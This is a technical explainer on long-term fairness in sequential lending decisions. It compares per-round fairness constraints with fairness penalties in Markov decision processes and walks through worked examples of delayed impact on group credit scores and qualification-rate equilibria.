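# Per-round fairness constraints and long-term fairness rewards in Markov decision processes

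## Repeated decisions and the ways to make them fair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups, such as women and men or people of different races. Most of its definitions apply to a single batch of decisions. For example, a bank uses a rule to approve or refuse a set of loan applications, and an analyst compares the results for two groups. But lenders, employers and schools make decisions repeatedly, and their earlier decisions change the populations they later decide about. Research on this repeated case is called long-term fairness. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with static fairness, which treats the population as constant.

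When a lender decides on applications once a year, each year's decisions can affect the number, scores or qualifications of later applicants, an effect called population feedback. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, observe that an approved loan can pay for training that leads to a raise or become a burdensome debt. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, model the possibility that a refused applicant turns to more expensive credit and comes back poorer. In the model from *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), groups that are constantly refused gradually stop applying. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, mention applicants who instead respond to a refusal by working on their credit scores.

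A lender whose decisions change the population it lends to can pursue fairness in two ways. It can require equal treatment of groups in every round, which is a per-round constraint, or it can subtract a penalty for unfairness from the profit that the system maximises over time. The choice matters because equal treatment in each round does not guarantee equality later and can harm the group it is meant to protect.

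### A lender's decisions as a Markov decision process

The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and affects the next state. In the loan model of Wen and colleagues, the state is an applicant's credit record, given by two numbers, α and β, which are roughly counts of evidence for and against the applicant. The lender estimates the chance of repayment as α/(α + β) and can either offer a loan or deny it. The transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A repayment adds one to α, a default adds one to β, and a denial can add a fixed amount τ to β to represent the damage that refusal does.

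The reward is the lender's profit in the round. In the simplest case, the lender gains the interest if the borrower repays, loses the principal if the borrower defaults, and gets zero after a refusal. The lender maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the first round's reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the applicant got there.

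Suppose a loan applicant has the record α = 3, β = 1, so the estimated chance of repayment is 75 per cent. The loan is 1,000 and the interest is 320. The expected profit this year is 0.75 × 320 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −10, so a myopic policy, which maximises only the present round's reward, refuses the loan. But if the applicant repays, the record improves to α = 4, β = 1, the estimate rises to 80 per cent, and a second loan has an expected profit of 0.8 × 320 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 56. With γ = 0.9, the possible second loan is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 56 = 37.8 today, more than the expected loss of 10 on the first. A far-sighted policy, which maximises reward over many rounds and counts the effect of its decisions on later states, therefore approves the loan. Fairness plays no part in either decision yet, and the policies differ only because the far-sighted one counts population feedback.

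### One applicant or a whole population

In the example, the state describes one person. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023), the state is the distribution of features, outcomes and group membership across the whole population, and the action is the classifier that the lender applies to everyone in that round.

Rateike and colleagues show how individual changes in score determine the change in each group's score distribution. To get the share of a group that will have score k next year, they multiply the share that has each score x now by the probability of moving from x to k, then sum over all x. That probability depends on the policy, the chance of repayment at score x, and how loans, repayments and defaults change scores.

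Suppose there are only two scores, and the lender approves everyone with a high score and nobody with a low one. Each year, 80 per cent of high scorers repay and keep their score, while the rest default and drop to a low score. Another 10 per cent of low scorers climb to a high score by other means. If 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B start with high scores, then after a year the shares are 0.8 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 59 per cent and 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 38 per cent. The gap has narrowed from 30 points to 21, but both groups are worse off. If the lender keeps this policy, both shares eventually settle at one third.

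Each applicant has a score and a group and either gets the loan or does not, so a group gap exists only across many applicants. When the state is one applicant, the gap is a difference between averages over all the states that the policy produces, so it cannot be a function of the state and the action. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but Wen and colleagues prove that under a fairness constraint the optimal policy may have to randomise. They also prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies the constraint. A policy that satisfies it always exists when a person's benefit depends only on the decision, as with a loan offer, because the lender can approve everyone with the same probability.

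When the state is the population, the gap is a function of state and action, so a lender can cap it or subtract it from profit. But the problem becomes much larger, with continuous states and actions, and the lender must estimate the state from a sample. Yin and colleagues add that some gaps lie in the population itself, such as a difference in qualification rates (the share of each group that would succeed if accepted). The lender's choice of classifier cannot change this difference within the round, so it changes only through the transitions.

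In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) model one randomly drawn individual and note that the same model describes a finite population in which everyone in a group faces the same policy. This seems to also require that a person's future not depend on how the lender treats other people. That condition fails in the model of Palit and colleagues, where people's willingness to apply depends on the pattern of approvals and the state is the whole cohort of applicants.

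### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Two definitions of equal treatment recur throughout this literature. Write a = 1 for an acceptance and Y = 1 for a person who would succeed if accepted. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups:

P(a = 1 | group A) = P(a = 1 | group B).

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among those who would succeed:

P(a = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(a = 1 | Y = 1, group B).

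The second comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which explains it with loans. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, while the chances of people who would default may differ between groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B are good borrowers, meaning they would repay. A lender who approves 60 people from each group satisfies demographic parity. But if those approved include 56 good borrowers from group A and 45 from group B, the lender has approved 70 per cent of good borrowers in group A (56 of 80) and 90 per cent in group B (45 of 50), so equal opportunity fails by 20 percentage points. If the lender instead approves 60 people from group A, including 56 good borrowers, and 40 from group B, including 35 good borrowers,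 it approves 70 per cent of good borrowers in both groups. Equal opportunity then holds, but demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points because the acceptance rates are 60 and 40 per cent.

Equal opportunity is harder to check, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Data of this kind have selective labels, meaning that the outcome appears only for people who were accepted. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that computing the equal opportunity gap among accepted applicants alone always gives zero, however unfair the policy, because the acceptance rate among them is 100 per cent in every group.

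Both definitions concern decisions. Palit and colleagues contrast them with a measure of outcomes, the difference between the groups' average wealth. They point out that approval rates among creditworthy applicants can be equal across groups while the groups' wealth diverges. Anyone who claims that a policy "closes the gap" therefore has to specify which gap they mean.

### Three optimisation problems

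Let rₜ be the lender's reward in round t, let Δₜ be the size of the group gap in that round, in whichever quantity fairness is meant to equalise, and let there be T rounds. Leaving discounting aside, the lender can solve any of these problems:

| Approach | Maximise the expected value of | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Per-round constraint | r₁ + … + r_T | Δₜ ≤ ω in every round t |
| Fairness penalty | (r₁ − λΔ₁) + … + (r_T − λΔ_T) | no limit on the gap |
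| Long-run constraint | r₁ + … + r_T | (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)/T ≤ c |

Here ω and c are tolerances, and the fairness weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against profit. Papers scale λ differently. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues vary λ from 0 to 1 and minimise (1 − λ) times the lender's loss plus λ times unfairness, so a weight of 0.75 on their scale corresponds to a weight of 3 in the table.

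The three problems can pick three different policies from the same menu. Imagine that a lender has these options over two rounds:

| Policy | Gap in round 1 | Gap in round 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 points | 5 points | 90 |
| Uneven | 10 points | 0 points | 100 |
| Lax | 20 points | 20 points | 120 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the per-round constraint leaves only the even policy. The long-run constraint with the same tolerance also admits the uneven one, which earns more. This holds in general: a policy that keeps every round's gap under 5 points keeps the average under 5 points as well, so the long-run constraint can never cost more profit than the per-round constraint at the same tolerance. The penalty rules nothing out. At λ = 0.5 per point the lax policy wins, with 120 − 20 = 100 against 95 and 85. At λ = 1 the uneven policy wins with 90. No value of λ selects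 the even policy, because its total gap equals that of the uneven policy and its profit is lower. (A penalty on the square of the gap could select it, since squaring makes one large gap worse than two small ones.)

Fairness "over the whole period" is ambiguous, and *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. In the first round, a bank refuses its single blue applicant and all 100 red ones. In the second, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the single red one. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 0 per cent in the first round and 100 per cent in the second, so every Δₜ is zero and the bank passes both constraints in the table. Over the two rounds, however, it approves 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

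Xu and colleagues therefore divide total approvals by total applications. Wen and colleagues instead compare discounted averages of what each group receives, which gives early rounds more weight, while Rateike and colleagues place their conditions on the distribution at which the population finally settles.

### When to measure fairness and how to enforce it

Comparisons of "constraints" with "rewards" often run two questions together. One is when to measure fairness, in each round or over time. The other is how to enforce it, by a constraint or through the reward. The answers combine freely, and all four combinations exist:

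| | Enforced by a constraint | Enforced through the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in each round | Deng and colleagues: maximise total reward, with equal rates at every step | A comparison agent in Yu and colleagues: subtract each step's gap above a threshold from that step's reward |
| Fairness over time | Wen and colleagues: maximise total reward, with equal discounted benefits for both groups | Xu and colleagues: maximise total reward minus a weighted, squared gap in approvals over the whole period |

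The top right cell comes from Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. They use that agent as a baseline and object that someone has to choose the weight in advance and then justify it.

The two columns are more alike than they look, because a common way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust its weight. In the simulator of Palit and colleagues, the weight rises while the policy violates the constraint and decays once it complies. The columns differ mostly in what a person fixes beforehand, which is the permitted gap for a constraint and the exchange rate between profit and fairness for a reward.

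A per-round constraint can be paired with either a myopic or a far-sighted policy. Much of the early work on repeated decisions used a myopic one, while Deng and colleagues keep the constraint but let the lender plan ahead. When a per-round constraint gives bad results under a myopic policy, the cause may be the short horizon rather than the constraint. Gohar and colleagues list the tension between fairness at each step and fairness over the whole run among the questions that need more work.

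### What proofs, simulations and field studies can establish

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Rateike and colleagues use a theorem showing that a group's scores converge to one fixed distribution from any starting point, as in the example where both groups ended at one third. The theorem assumes that every score can be reached from every other and that scores don't move in a fixed cycle. Their model also assumes that people react to decisions the same way every year, and a proof can't establish whether actual borrowers do.

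Simulations let researchers try policies that no lender could responsibly try on people, but the results depend on the behaviour the researchers programmed. In the simulator of Palit and colleagues, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, while in the loan model of Wen and colleagues, it worsens the applicant's record. Generous lending to risky applicants will probably seem less harmful to them in the first than in the second, and researchers cannot tell from either simulation which assumption is closer to the truth.

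Researchers need data from real decisions, but these are hard to get in a useful form. Palit and colleagues note that standard credit datasets are snapshots under a single acceptance rule. They consider a live trial of long-term harm ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation, since it would mean deploying a rule that is expected to fail. Granting some loans at random would show how applicants who would otherwise be refused repay. But Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that two people with similar features could then get different answers, possibly in breach of European non-discrimination law. They also cite an experiment in which randomised strategies overtook a fixed rule only at the fiftieth step, which would take about fifty years for a lender who decides once a year. Field studies can thus show what happened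 under the rules that lenders used, but researchers need a model of how applicants respond to work out what another rule would have done.

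## One round of lending: proofs of when equal rates help or harm

The simplest case of population feedback lasts one round. A bank decides on loan applications, borrowers repay or default, and their credit scores change once. For this case, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that maximise profit subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. The paper proves that either constraint can raise the average score of a disadvantaged group, leave it unchanged or lower it. Either constraint can lower the average even where the unconstrained bank would have raised it.

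### Scores, profits and the outcome curve

In the model, a person with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), whichever group they belong to. This probability determines the bank's expected profit on a loan, u, and the borrower's expected change in score, s. Suppose the bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default, while a repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default takes away 150. Then

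u = ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4,

s = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

The bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8 and the borrower at ρ = 2/3. People with ρ between these values gain points from a loan on average, but the bank loses money on them.

Refused applicants keep their scores, so the change in a group's mean score is the share of the group at each score, multiplied by the chance of acceptance there and by s, summed over all scores.

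Liu and colleagues prove that if u and s both rise with the score, then at any given acceptance rate, accepting the highest scorers is best for both the bank and the group's mean score. A group's acceptance rate therefore determines its mean score change, and the outcome curve plots this change against the acceptance rate. The curve starts at zero, rises as long as the next borrower has a positive s, and then falls. It has only one peak because each additional borrower is a worse risk than the one before.

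A policy causes improvement if the group's mean score rises, stagnation if it stays the same, and active harm if it falls. It causes relative harm if the mean ends up lower than it would under the profit-maximising bank, and relative improvement if the mean ends up higher. A policy causes both improvement and relative harm when the mean rises by less than it would have without the fairness rule.

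### Why the unconstrained bank causes no active harm

Take two groups with three kinds of applicant:

| Chance of repayment ρ | Bank's expected profit u | Expected score change s | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | −82.5 | 50% | 10% |

The unconstrained bank lends only to people with ρ = 0.9. It accepts 20 per cent of A, whose mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points, and 70 per cent of B, whose mean rises by 36.75.

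Liu and colleagues assume that whenever a loan is profitable in expectation, the borrower's score also rises in expectation. They justify this on the grounds that a bank can lose the whole principal but earns only the interest. The assumption holds here because a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns it, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as a repayment raises it. The bank makes only profitable loans, so under this assumption each loan raises the borrower's score in expectation, and the group's mean score cannot fall.

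The result depends on the ratio of losses to gains. If high interest or good collateral lowered the bank's ratio to 1, it would break even at ρ = 0.5 and lend to people with ρ between 0.5 and 2/3, who lose points on average. The result also compares each group only with its own past. In the example, the unconstrained bank causes no active harm, but the gap in mean scores between A and B grows by 26.25 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the harm of wrongful refusals appears as a growing disparity.

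### Demographic parity

Under demographic parity the bank chooses one acceptance rate for both groups. Raising it means lending to the next person down in each group, and this pays as long as

g_A × u_A + g_B × u_B > 0,

where g_A and g_B are the groups' shares of the population, and u_A and u_B are the expected profits on the next borrower in each group.

Up to a lending rate of 20 per cent, the next borrower is profitable in both groups. From 20 to 50 per cent, the bank loses 0.5 on each new borrower in A and gains 0.5 on each in B, so it keeps raising the rate if B is the larger group. From 50 to 70 per cent, it loses 2.5 on each new borrower in A and gains 0.5 on each in B, so it keeps raising the rate only if B is more than five times as large as A. Above 70 per cent, it loses money on each new borrower in both groups.

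If B is twice as large as A, the bank therefore stops at 50 per cent. A's mean score rises by 10.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 12.75 points, which is the peak of its outcome curve and a relative improvement. If B is nine times as large, the bank continues to 70 per cent, and A's mean changes by 12.75 − 0.2 × 82.5 = −3.75 points, which is active harm. The members of A start with the same scores in both cases, but the results differ because, when A is a small minority, bad loans to A cost the bank less than refusing good borrowers in B.

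Liu and colleagues prove in general that if lending to A at the rate the unconstrained bank uses for B would lower A's mean score, then demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough part of the population. In the example, relative harm to A begins at an acceptance rate of about 53 per cent and active harm at about 65.5 per cent. When B is very large, the common rate settles at the share of B that is profitable to lend to, so a different group B could put A almost anywhere on its curve, including the point where A's mean score does not change.

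### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity concerns the applicants who would repay. They make up 54 per cent of A (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) and 80 per cent of B. The unconstrained bank lends to a third of these applicants in A and 79 per cent in B.

Suppose there are 100 people in A and 900 in B. If the bank also lends to everyone in A with ρ = 0.7, the share of A's good borrowers who get loans rises to 72 per cent. Any further loans in A would be at ρ = 0.3, where three borrowers in ten repay and the bank loses an average of 2.5 per loan. Raising the share by another percentage point in both groups would lose the bank 4.5 in A and earn it 4.0 in B, so it stops at 72 per cent and cuts B's acceptance rate from 70 to 64 per cent to match. It accepts 50 per cent of A, and A's mean score rises by 12.75 points. With the same two groups, demographic parity causes active harm.

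That advantage does not always hold. If B were eleven times as large as A, the bank would keep lending to all the profitable borrowers in B and so would accept about 62 per cent of A. A's mean would then rise by only 3.1 points, a relative harm. If B were ten times as large as A, with ρ = 0.9 for 90 per cent of its members and ρ = 0.7 for the other 10 per cent, the bank would accept about 86 per cent of A, and A's mean would fall by nearly 17 points.

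Equal opportunity can also cause relative harm by reducing loans to the disadvantaged group. In one version of an example from Liu and colleagues, 80 per cent of group A have a high score and 20 per cent a very low one, while 90 per cent of group B have the same high score and 10 per cent a middling one. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends only to the high scorers. It accepts a smaller share of A than of B, but because A's low scorers seldom repay, it lends to 95 per cent of the people in A who would repay and 94 per cent of those in B. If A is the smaller group, the cheapest way for the bank to equalise these two rates is to lend slightly less to A. Demographic parity never reduces loans to a group that the unconstrained bank accepts at the lower rate.

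So neither constraint is always better for the disadvantaged group, A. But Liu and colleagues prove a partial ranking when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards, and the repayment probability ρ rises linearly with the score. In that case, if lending to everyone above A's average score would not lower A's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity causes improvement for some range of A's share of the population.

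### The simulation on credit scores

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. These credit scores range from 300 to 850. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white consumers, set their population shares at 18 and 82 per cent, and estimated ρ at each score from the proportion of people who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They let ρ differ between the groups, as it does in the data. A repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points, and a default lowered it by 150.

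When the bank lost 4 on a default for every 1 it gained on a repayment, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not, and they had similar effects on the group. When the bank lost 10 for every 1, none of the three rules lowered the group's mean score. This bank breaks even only at a repayment probability of ρ = 0.91, so without a constraint it turns away many people who would gain from a loan, and a fairness rule can add many loans before the mean score falls.

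The score distributions and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions. The result also depends on the population shares, which Valdrighi and colleagues put at 12 and 88 per cent in the same data. Their figures would probably make the harm worse, because a smaller minority raises the common acceptance rate under demographic parity.

A bank in the model knows ρ exactly, whereas a real lender has to predict repayment. Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, generated 100,000 applicants from the same data and trained four standard types of model to predict who would repay. They kept the score changes of +75 and −150 and applied two off-the-shelf methods for making predictions fairer, with five fairness definitions. Most combinations did not improve the Black group's mean score change,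 and the rest improved it only minimally. The white group usually benefited.

This is probably partly because these models are trained for accuracy rather than profit. A classifier that counts both kinds of error equally approves anyone with ρ above 0.5, but borrowers gain only above 2/3. Such a model already lends too much before anyone adds a fairness rule, contrary to the assumption of Liu and colleagues. Lending more to Black applicants then lowers that group's mean, and lending less to white applicants raises theirs.

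### When the bank underestimates a group

Liu and colleagues find a stronger case for fairness rules when the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. They prove that this error reduces the group's acceptance rate under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the error meets one more condition. The unconstrained bank then lends the group too little, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help.

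In the example, suppose the bank mistakes half of the people in A with ρ = 0.9 for people with ρ = 0.7. Without a constraint, it now accepts only 10 per cent of A, and A's mean rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Any acceptance rate between 10 and 59 per cent is a relative improvement on that, whereas the range was 20 to 53 per cent without the error. But if B is nine times as large, demographic parity still leads the bank to accept 70 per cent of A, and A's mean still falls by 3.75 points, because the harm comes from loans to A's worst borrowers, whom the error doesn't affect.

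### A penalty in place of the constraint

A bank could instead subtract from its profit a fairness penalty proportional to the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Liu and colleagues prove that as the penalty's weight λ grows from zero, group A's acceptance rate moves steadily from the profit-maximising rate to the rate under the strict constraint. They prove the same for a penalty on the equal opportunity gap. With a penalty proportional to the gap, the bank reaches the constrained solution at some finite λ, and increasing λ further has no effect.

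With B nine times as large as A, profit measured per applicant and the gap in acceptance rates as a fraction between 0 and 1, the example gives:

| Fairness weight λ | Bank accepts of A | Bank accepts of B | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 20% | 70% | +10.5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.25 | 50% | 70% | +12.75 |
| Above 0.25 | 70% | 70% | −3.75 |

The boundaries come from the cost of lending more to A. Members of A make up a tenth of the applicants, so each unit increase in A's acceptance rate costs the bank 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if the added borrowers have ρ = 0.7, and 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 if they have ρ = 0.3. The bank makes each type of loan when λ exceeds its cost.

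A penalty on the one-round gap can therefore help or harm in the same way as the constraint. A moderate weight does best for A here, but the bank cannot tell this from the acceptance gap, which keeps shrinking as λ rises, even after A's mean score begins to fall. To choose a good weight, the bank would need to know the outcome curve.

### Maximising the group's score gain directly

If the bank does know the outcome curve, Liu and colleagues propose an alternative: maximise the change in A's mean score while losing no more than a fixed amount of profit. The bank does this by raising A's acceptance rate until it reaches the peak of the curve or the lost profit reaches the limit. The calculation does not involve group B.

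For 100 people in A and 900 in B, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Change in A's mean score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | 325 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −3.75 | 260 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 64% | +12.75 | 284 |
| Largest score gain for A, with a profit budget of 15 | 50% | 70% | +12.75 | 310 |

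The outcome-based rule helps A as much as equal opportunity does and costs the bank less, because it doesn't refuse any profitable borrowers in B. But it requires separate score thresholds for the two groups, which Liu and colleagues note could face legal challenges. It also gives people who would repay a different chance of getting a loan depending on their group, so anyone who values equal opportunity for its own sake has a reason to reject it.

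Maximising a mean also hides losses to individuals. At an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, 50 members of A get loans. On average, 39 of them repay and gain 75 points each, while 11 default and lose 150 each. Under profit maximisation, only 2 would default.

The rule depends on an accurate forecast of score changes. Suppose a repayment adds 50 points instead of 75. Borrowers break even at ρ = 0.75, which is still below the bank's break-even point of 0.8, so the assumption behind the no-harm result holds. But people with ρ = 0.7 lose 10 points on average, the peak of A's curve moves back to 20 per cent, and accepting 50 per cent becomes a relative harm.

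*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) calls it a very strong assumption that the bank knows these quantities. Repayment is the hardest to estimate because the bank observes it only for people who received loans, a problem known as selective labels. In the paper's experiment, a simple regression on a profit-maximising bank's past loans made large errors for policies with low score thresholds, since that bank had seldom lent to low scorers. A method that corrects for who received loans in the past had smaller errors. A fairness rule extends credit to low scorers, so the bank has the least data on the people whose repayment it most needs to estimate.

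Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, build the uncertainty into the learning algorithm. They prove that the probability of the algorithm returning a model with an unfair delayed impact is below a tolerance that the user sets. The algorithm also finds a fair model if one exists, under mild assumptions and with enough training data.

### If a refusal does harm

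Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. They concede that a refused application can lower a score in reality, but consider the effect small next to that of a default. Creager and colleagues object that going without a loan may cause further financial trouble. The assumption remains common. Valdrighi and colleagues also make it in the lending simulation of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

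The outcome curve can include a drop in score for applicants who are refused. Liu and colleagues show that the curve then keeps its general shape but shifts vertically, and that their results still hold as long as the profit-maximising bank does not lower the group's mean score. In the example, suppose each refusal lowers the applicant's score by r points. The profit-maximising bank refuses 80 per cent of A, so A's mean changes by 10.5 − 0.8r, and the condition fails once r exceeds about 13.1. Under demographic parity with B nine times as large, A's mean changes by −3.75 − 0.3r.

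Once r exceeds about 13 points, the unconstrained bank causes active harm. Once r exceeds 28.5 points, demographic parity is better for A than the unconstrained bank, although A's mean falls under both. At r = 50, A's mean changes by −29.5 under the unconstrained bank and by −18.75 under demographic parity. In this example, demographic parity is therefore worse for A only if a refusal lowers a score by less than about a fifth as much as a default does. Only evidence on real borrowers can show whether this is the case.

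In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues add a cost of refusal to the same model and then apply the bank's rule a second time, to the changed scores. Their fairness measure is the refusal rate of the worse-off group, so the bank never improves it by refusing more people in the other group. They consider a disadvantaged applicant on whom the bank just breaks even. They prove that if this applicant would cost the bank less in the second round after being accepted than after being refused, some larger fairness weight is at least as good as a very small one for both the bank and the worse-off group in that round, and better for at least one of them.

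They tested this on the TransUnion scores, with each refusal lowering an applicant's score by 50 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, every weight on fairness below about 0.19 was a mistake in this sense. But when they measured fairness as the difference in acceptance rates, the bank also became stricter with white applicants, and its second-round loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. Further lending lowers the refusal rate, but with the same 50-point drop for a refusal and changes of +75 and −150 for loans, it raises the group's mean score only while the new borrowers' ρ stays above 4/9. Below that, a loan lowers their scores more on average than a refusal would.

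### If there is more than one round

Liu and colleagues justify studying a single round by arguing that the designers of a lending system usually know when it will be reviewed and possibly redesigned. They add that over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions.

Creager and colleagues extended the model to several rounds under equal opportunity and tested what happens if the repayment probabilities leave out differences between the groups. The bank's profits changed little, but the groups' score changes were more sensitive to the error. A bank that tracked only its profits could miss this error.

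A one-round result can also be misleading about the long run. In a simulation in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity at first causes active harm to the advantaged group, but both groups eventually settle in a better position than they started in. Equal opportunity does well in the one-round simulation but less well in Palit and colleagues' many-round simulation, where the lender meets the constraint early and then behaves much like a profit maximiser, and between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never receive a loan.

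## Many rounds: proofs of where groups end up under a repeated fairness rule

When a lender applies the same fairness rule every year, each year's decisions change the people it will decide about later. Liu and colleagues study one such change. Other researchers study where the groups' qualification rates eventually settle, and call a rate an equilibrium if another round of decisions leaves it unchanged. They prove different results about whether a per-round constraint brings the groups' rates closer together, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people become qualified.

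### Four transition probabilities

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) model a lender or employer that sees each person's group and a score, but not whether the person is qualified. Qualified people tend to have higher scores. The lender or employer gains a fixed amount from accepting a qualified person and loses a fixed amount from accepting an unqualified one. Its policy is myopic. In each round, it chooses the score thresholds that earn the most in that round while satisfying demographic parity or equal opportunity, without considering later rounds.

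After each decision, people can gain, keep or lose their qualification. Four numbers give the probability of being qualified in the next round:

| | Rejected now | Accepted now |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | T₀₀ | T₀₁ |
| Qualified now | T₁₀ | T₁₁ |

These numbers can differ between groups. They combine everything that affects the outcome, including people's willingness to make an effort, the cost of that effort and the support they get from their community.

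If a group's qualification rate is α in one round, its rate in the next round is

g₀(1 − α) + g₁α,

where g₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified and g₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified. Both depend on the decisions. For example, g₀ is T₀₀ times the share of unqualified people who get a rejection, plus T₀₁ times the share who get an acceptance. If the acceptance rates stay fixed, the qualification rate settles at g₀/(g₀ + 1 − g₁).

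Suppose acceptance helps, with T₀₀ = 0.1, T₀₁ = 0.4, T₁₀ = 0.5 and T₁₁ = 0.9. A lenient lender accepts 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people. Then g₀ = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and g₁ = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the qualification rate settles at 0.16/0.34, or about 0.47. If a strict lender accepts 50 per cent and 5 per cent respectively, the rate settles at about 0.28.

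Now swap the values for rejected and accepted people, so that T₀₀ = 0.4, T₀₁ = 0.1, T₁₀ = 0.9 and T₁₁ = 0.5. The order reverses:

| | Final rate, lenient lender | Final rate, strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Acceptance weakens the motive | 0.45 | 0.56 |

An accepted person may gain resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or may see less reason to keep making an effort, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect.

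With fixed acceptance rates, a group's final rate does not depend on where it starts. Under the lenient lender in the first row, the distance to the final rate is multiplied by g₁ − g₀ = 0.66 each round. Two groups with the same transition probabilities and the same acceptance rates therefore converge to the same rate, however far apart they start.

### When the threshold responds to the group

In the model, however, acceptance rates depend on qualification rates. When more people in a group are qualified, an applicant with a middling score is more likely to be qualified, so the lender lowers its threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds change continuously with the qualification rates and all the transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

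If acceptance helps people become qualified, there may be several equilibria, because a higher qualification rate leads to a lower threshold, which raises the rate further. If acceptance weakens their motive to become qualified, the lower threshold pulls the rate back down, and without a fairness constraint there is only one equilibrium.

At an equilibrium, the number of unqualified people per qualified person, 1/α − 1, equals h = (1 − g₁)/g₀. Zhang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if, for each group, the derivative of h with respect to the other group's qualification rate is always below 1 in absolute value. When acceptance helps, the derivative with respect to the group's own rate must also meet this bound. These conditions hold if acceptance and rejection have similar enough effects on people's later qualifications.

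A group may never settle at an equilibrium, even when only one exists. Zhang and colleagues simulated detention decisions using data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Where detention lowered later reoffending, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29 per cent of the settings they tried. A high rate led to more detention, which lowered the rate, which led to less detention.

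A small example shows how two equilibria can separate identical groups. Suppose that scores have the same meaning in both groups:

| Score | Share of qualified people | Share of unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 20% | 80% |

The lender gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one, so it accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. Medium scorers meet this test only if more than a third of their group is qualified. Under the probabilities for the case where acceptance helps, the qualified share of group B settles at 0.47 if it starts between one third and four fifths, and the qualified share of group A settles at 0.28 if it starts below one third. In every round, the lender correctly judges medium scorers in A to be a bad risk, but they would not be a bad risk if it had accepted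 medium scorers in A earlier.

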